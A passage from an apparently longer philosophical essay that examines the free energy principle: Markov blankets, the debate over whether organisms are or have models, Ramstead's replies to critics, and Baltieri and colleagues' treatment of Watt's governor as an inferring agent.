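To describe organisms that act, Da Costa and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which influence the outside. In their picture of a bacterium, the membrane's states are sensory and those of the protein filaments under it are active. The active states look as if they were keeping the system in its steady state, which Da Costa and colleagues interpret as its goal. The steady state replaces the good set that an observer had to choose in Virgo and colleagues' theorem.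 But a system's usual condition isn't always one that anybody wants, and on this interpretation the faulty thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F would have that temperature as its goal.

### Being a model and having one

Writers on the free energy principle make three claims that are easy to confuse: that an organism is a model of its *niche* (the surroundings it lives in), that it has a model of its niche, and that a scientist can model the organism as if it were drawing inferences. The shed satisfies two of these claims and does not support the other.

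| Claim | What would make it true | Is it true of the shed? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is a model of its niche | Its states reflect the statistics of its surroundings | Yes |
| The system has a model | Something inside it works as a model, and the system uses it | No |
| A scientist can model it as if it inferred | A description in terms of inference fits its behaviour | Yes |

Seth and Tsakiris (2018) contrasted being a model with having one. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) use Watt's governor to explain the difference in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They say the governor is a model of its environment to an external observer, but doesn't have a model that it uses to perform inference. They think brains are better described as having models if they predict their sensory input and work to reduce the errors. Having a model might also help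 explain abilities such as imagining what isn't there and considering what would have happened otherwise.

Virgo and colleagues borrowed these terms but gave the observer a different role. In their theorem, even a doorstop has a model, because an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it. For Seth and colleagues, the observer is involved when a system merely is a model. A reader who takes the theorem's "has a model" in Seth and colleagues' sense will wrongly conclude that it proves something about the machinery inside regulators.

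Seth and colleagues also propose a practical test. A scientist has good reason to say that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads her to new, testable predictions that she wouldn't have made without it. In the orbit experiment, for example, someone who thought that the astronauts had an internal model of gravity could predict that they would move too early to catch a ball that didn't accelerate. She would have had no particular reason to expect this mistake if she had noticed only that people on Earth catch balls as if they were making inferences. Passing the test gives scientists a reason to adopt the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Seth and colleagues also think that having a model comes in degrees.

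The claims also support different theories of the mind. Venter (2021), in *Toward an Embodied, Embedded Predictive Processing Account*, contrasts two of them. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy holds that the brain has a model and must infer even its own body, while *enactivists* explain cognition by the whole organism's engagement with its surroundings. Venter thinks the brain's representations matter, but that the whole embodied agent reduces free energy by being a model of its niche. She also distinguishes the free energy principle from the theory that brains work by reducing prediction errors. The principle applies even to some things that aren't alive, so it doesn't explain what makes human cognition special. Evidence that certain brain cells signal prediction errors would support the claim that the brain has a model, but a proof that all persisting systems reduce free energy would not.

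### Drawing a blanket and finding a boundary

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as an aid to reasoning with probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts his example of a burglar alarm to show what they were for. A burglar or the neighbour's cat can set off the alarm by moving in the house, and a power surge can also set it off. A neighbour called Gloria phones the owner if she hears it.

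The Markov blanket of "something moved" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. If the owner knows about all four, she learns nothing more from a call from Gloria about whether anything moved. The blanket saves her some calculation, but it is not a physical boundary. It also depends on which variables she includes. If she adds the signal from the motion sensor to the alarm, that signal replaces the alarm and the power surge in the blanket, although nothing in the house has changed.

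Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets". They argue that writers on the free energy principle have turned them into "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. Some of these writers use blankets to decide where a mind ends. Suppose a man with a poor memory relies on a notebook. A modeller can put the notebook inside or outside the blanket, depending on which variables she treats as internal, so the mathematics can't determine whether the notebook is part of his mind.

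Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, a scientist uses a model that contains blankets to learn about a system. In *inference within a model*, the system itself infers what lies beyond its blanket. They argue that only the second could settle questions about the boundaries of minds, and that it needs extra philosophical premises that don't follow from the success of the mathematics.

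Da Costa and colleagues' own paper contains an example that helps the critics. Leaving out the random noise, the external and internal states change as follows:

dη/dt = −η − 1.5b − 2μ

dμ/dt = 2η + 0.5b − μ

In the steady state, b is a perfect Markov blanket between η and μ. Yet μ appears in the equation for η, and η in the equation for μ, so the inside and the outside act on each other directly, even though the steady-state statistics don't show it. A statistical blanket therefore does not guarantee a physical boundary.

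A physical boundary may not be enough for a statistical blanket either. According to *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), the foundational papers assume that blankets arise when internal and external states have no direct connection. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption holds only in some cases. The title of the 2022 paper indicates that the trouble arises for systems out of equilibrium, which include all living things.

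Other philosophers have made the complaint more general. Mel Andrews argued in 2021 that the principle is a piece of mathematics that implies nothing about organisms until somebody adds assumptions connecting it to them. Thomas van Es argued in 2020 that its supporters conflate the models scientists use to understand organisms with models organisms use to find their way around. The wording of the technical papers makes this mistake easy. Da Costa and colleagues carefully write that internal states "appear to infer" external ones, but they also describe their work as "a physics of things that hold beliefs about other things".

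Even a blanket that coincided with a real boundary would reveal little about what is inside it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets to pick out objects in data. It treats two objects as equivalent if swapping their insides would not change how their boundaries behave. By this definition, the metal-strip thermostat and the chip thermostat described at the beginning are the same type of object if they always switch at the same moments. Finding out whether only the chip contains a model of the room would require looking inside the thermostats.

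### The replies

In *The empire strikes back* (2021), Maxwell Ramstead, who works with Friston, argues that a Pearl blanket and a Friston blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, rather than two kinds of blanket. He compares the blanket to the number 1, which is the same number whether it is placed among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, or among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do.

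The comparison partly supports his critics, because it shows that an object can lose a property when someone moves it to another setting. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that a Markov blanket's usefulness in calculations about burglars doesn't carry over to the boundaries of organisms.

Ramstead also argues that the principle is physics and doesn't require anyone to be a realist about it. For an *instrumentalist*, scientific models are useful fictions. On this view, when a scientist models an organism as inferring the causes of its sensations, the inference is part of her modelling. Ramstead credits the philosopher Alex Kiefer with the summary that "the best scientific model of the organism is a statistical model of its world".

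Treating every scientific model as a fiction answers the charge of confusing the model with the organism. But if a brain infers only in this fictional sense, inference doesn't distinguish it from a governor, and there is no longer a difference between having a model and being one. An instrumentalist also can't claim that a blanket shows where a mind really ends. Ramstead accepts this, since he describes the aim as building models of organisms' boundaries and testing them against data.

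Some commentators thought Bruineberg and colleagues had been too generous. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if Friston blankets exist, they don't do what supporters of the principle want them to do. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that the second research programme has no workable instrumentalist version. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", but the beholder can be the organism. To work out what its actions have caused, an organism needs to represent its own boundary and its relationship with the world. On that view, a drawn boundary could also be an internal model if the organism draws it.

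Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson defend the principle without giving up realism. They call it a "literalist fallacy" to infer that a model is only an instrument because it doesn't match the organism literally. Astronomers treat planets as points when they calculate orbits, but the planets' gravity is still real. The argument leaves realism open, but a realist still has to say which features of the model correspond to something in the organism. Supporters of the free energy principle would have to do this for the beliefs attributed to the organism, as astronomers can for mass and distance.

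Friston's collaborators have not always been instrumentalists in the same way. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, start from views like Egan's, on which the content of a representation is a gloss, and from the view that representations are useful fictions. They end with an "organism-centered fictionalism", which they say explains how living systems come to have states that are about things. This goes much further than claiming that scientists find it useful to describe organisms as having such states. If the organism itself uses the fiction to guide its behaviour, the fiction is hard to distinguish from an internal model.

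Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, claimed to disprove the charge that the principle, when properly used, confuses the scientist's map with the territory. Their tone had changed when they addressed the charge again in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024, revised February 2025). There they call inference "a useful explanatory fiction" and say that an object can conform to the principle without literally inferring anything. They also concede that people who use the principle risk mistaking features of the model for features of the world.

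In the 2025 version, Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics adds little. Any system with the right kind of boundary tends to move towards its more usual states, which is the same as reducing its surprisal. They add to surprisal a term D, the mismatch between attributed beliefs and correct probabilities, and stipulate that it is zero. Free energy then equals surprisal, so "the system reduces its free energy" describes the same motion as before. They call the step "seemingly vacuous" but defend it because it allows new interpretations, such as reading the system's existence as evidence about its environment.

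They also reverse the usual order of explanation. In their account, a thing is stable because it persists, and it counts as having performed inference simply because it exists. The inference therefore can't explain why the thing persists. A biologist who wants to know how a bacterium stays alive in a changing pond will learn more from the chemistry of its receptors than from the inference attributed to it.

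Ramstead and colleagues justify their freedom of interpretation by saying that a system's internal states are unobservable by construction, so "we can in principle tell any story that we like about them", provided the observable evidence supports it. That is true for an observer who sees only the blanket. But neuroscientists record from inside brains, and Da Costa and colleagues recommend collecting such recordings to test for a blanket and a synchronisation map. These recordings might also show that some of the stories are false.

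The 2025 paper also leaves the main question open, because it describes the fiction as one that the object itself "may or may not" entertain. An organism would have a model if it did entertain the fiction; otherwise it would only be a model in someone else's description. Other people's summaries of the theory can easily omit the fiction. For example, *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, a review from the same year, states that according to the principle, cognition works by trying to encode the most probable external state in the internal state.

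### Watt's governor as an inferring agent

Van Gelder had used the governor as an example of a device that works without representations, so it makes a good test case. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe it as an agent that infers the state of its engine. Two of them later co-wrote the paper on Pearl and Friston blankets. They begin by attributing to the governor a *generative model*, a set of assumptions about how its sensations arise:

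ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

In the model attributed to the governor, the angle of its arms, ψ, is a noisy measurement of a hidden state of the engine, x. This state moves towards a particular value, ψ₀, at a rate that depends on α. The terms z and w represent uncertainty about the measurement and about the engine, respectively.

Let m be the governor's best estimate of x. It can reduce its free energy by changing m to fit the angle, which counts as perception, or by changing the angle to fit m, which counts as action. The action, a, obeys

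da/dt = −cπ(ψ − m)

where c is a positive constant and π is the governor's confidence in its measurement.

To get from here to the real machine, Baltieri and colleagues make α enormous. The estimate m then settles almost immediately at ψ₀, whatever the arms are doing. The governor never really perceives anything, because it is permanently convinced that the angle should be ψ₀ and acts to make it so. If ψ₀ is 44° and the arms rise to 46°, the prediction error is 2° and the engine slows down. Since m is now just the constant ψ₀, the belief drops out of the equation:

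da/dt = −cπ(ψ − ψ₀)

Finally, they choose the constants so that the equation matches the textbook one for changes in the engine's speed near its steady state. This requires setting π equal to k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. Doubling the flywheel's inertia would therefore halve π, which represents the governor's confidence in its measurements, without any change to the arms.

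The attributed goal, ψ₀, is also odd. Watt wanted a constant speed, but ψ₀ is the angle that balances the present load, given by cos ψ₀ = G/k, where G is the torque from the load. With the half-metre arms of the earlier example, increasing the load by a ninth lowers ψ₀ from 44° to about 37° and the speed from 50 revolutions a minute to about 47. An engineer would call this drop of three revolutions a minute an error, but in the new description the governor has no error once it settles, because its goal changes with the load.

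Baltieri and colleagues also mention in a note that one could treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it observes. The room and the thermostat could swap roles in the same way in Virgo and colleagues' theorem. The equations do not determine that the governor is the one with beliefs.

They conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a "category mistake". The uncertainties z and w and the very large α are part of the observer's description, and no part of the machine corresponds to them. They compare the mistake to explaining the force between two electrons by saying that one calculates its distance from the other. They still value the method as a common mathematical language for control theory, neuroscience and psychology.

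Critics of the principle can use the governor to argue that a description in terms of inference fits too many systems. If it fits a device whose belief is a constant that cancels out of the equations, then its fitting a brain is no evidence that the brain contains a generative model. Ramstead and colleagues can accept every step of the derivation and conclude instead that the principle successfully describes even a governor, as a general principle of physics should. Their view doesn't require the governor to literally infer anything. The derivation can't settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that the description fits and still disagree about what that shows.

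We can learn from the governor what to look for in a brain. With a moderate α, the estimate m changes with the evidence instead of staying at ψ₀, so a system that worked this way would need some physical quantity that changed as m does. An experimenter could alter that quantity and see whether the animal acted on the altered estimate, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network. The recordings that Da Costa and colleagues propose, of an animal's brain, sense organs, muscles and surroundings, would test only whether its internal states match what is outside in the way that the synchronisation map requires, and the brick shed could pass that test.
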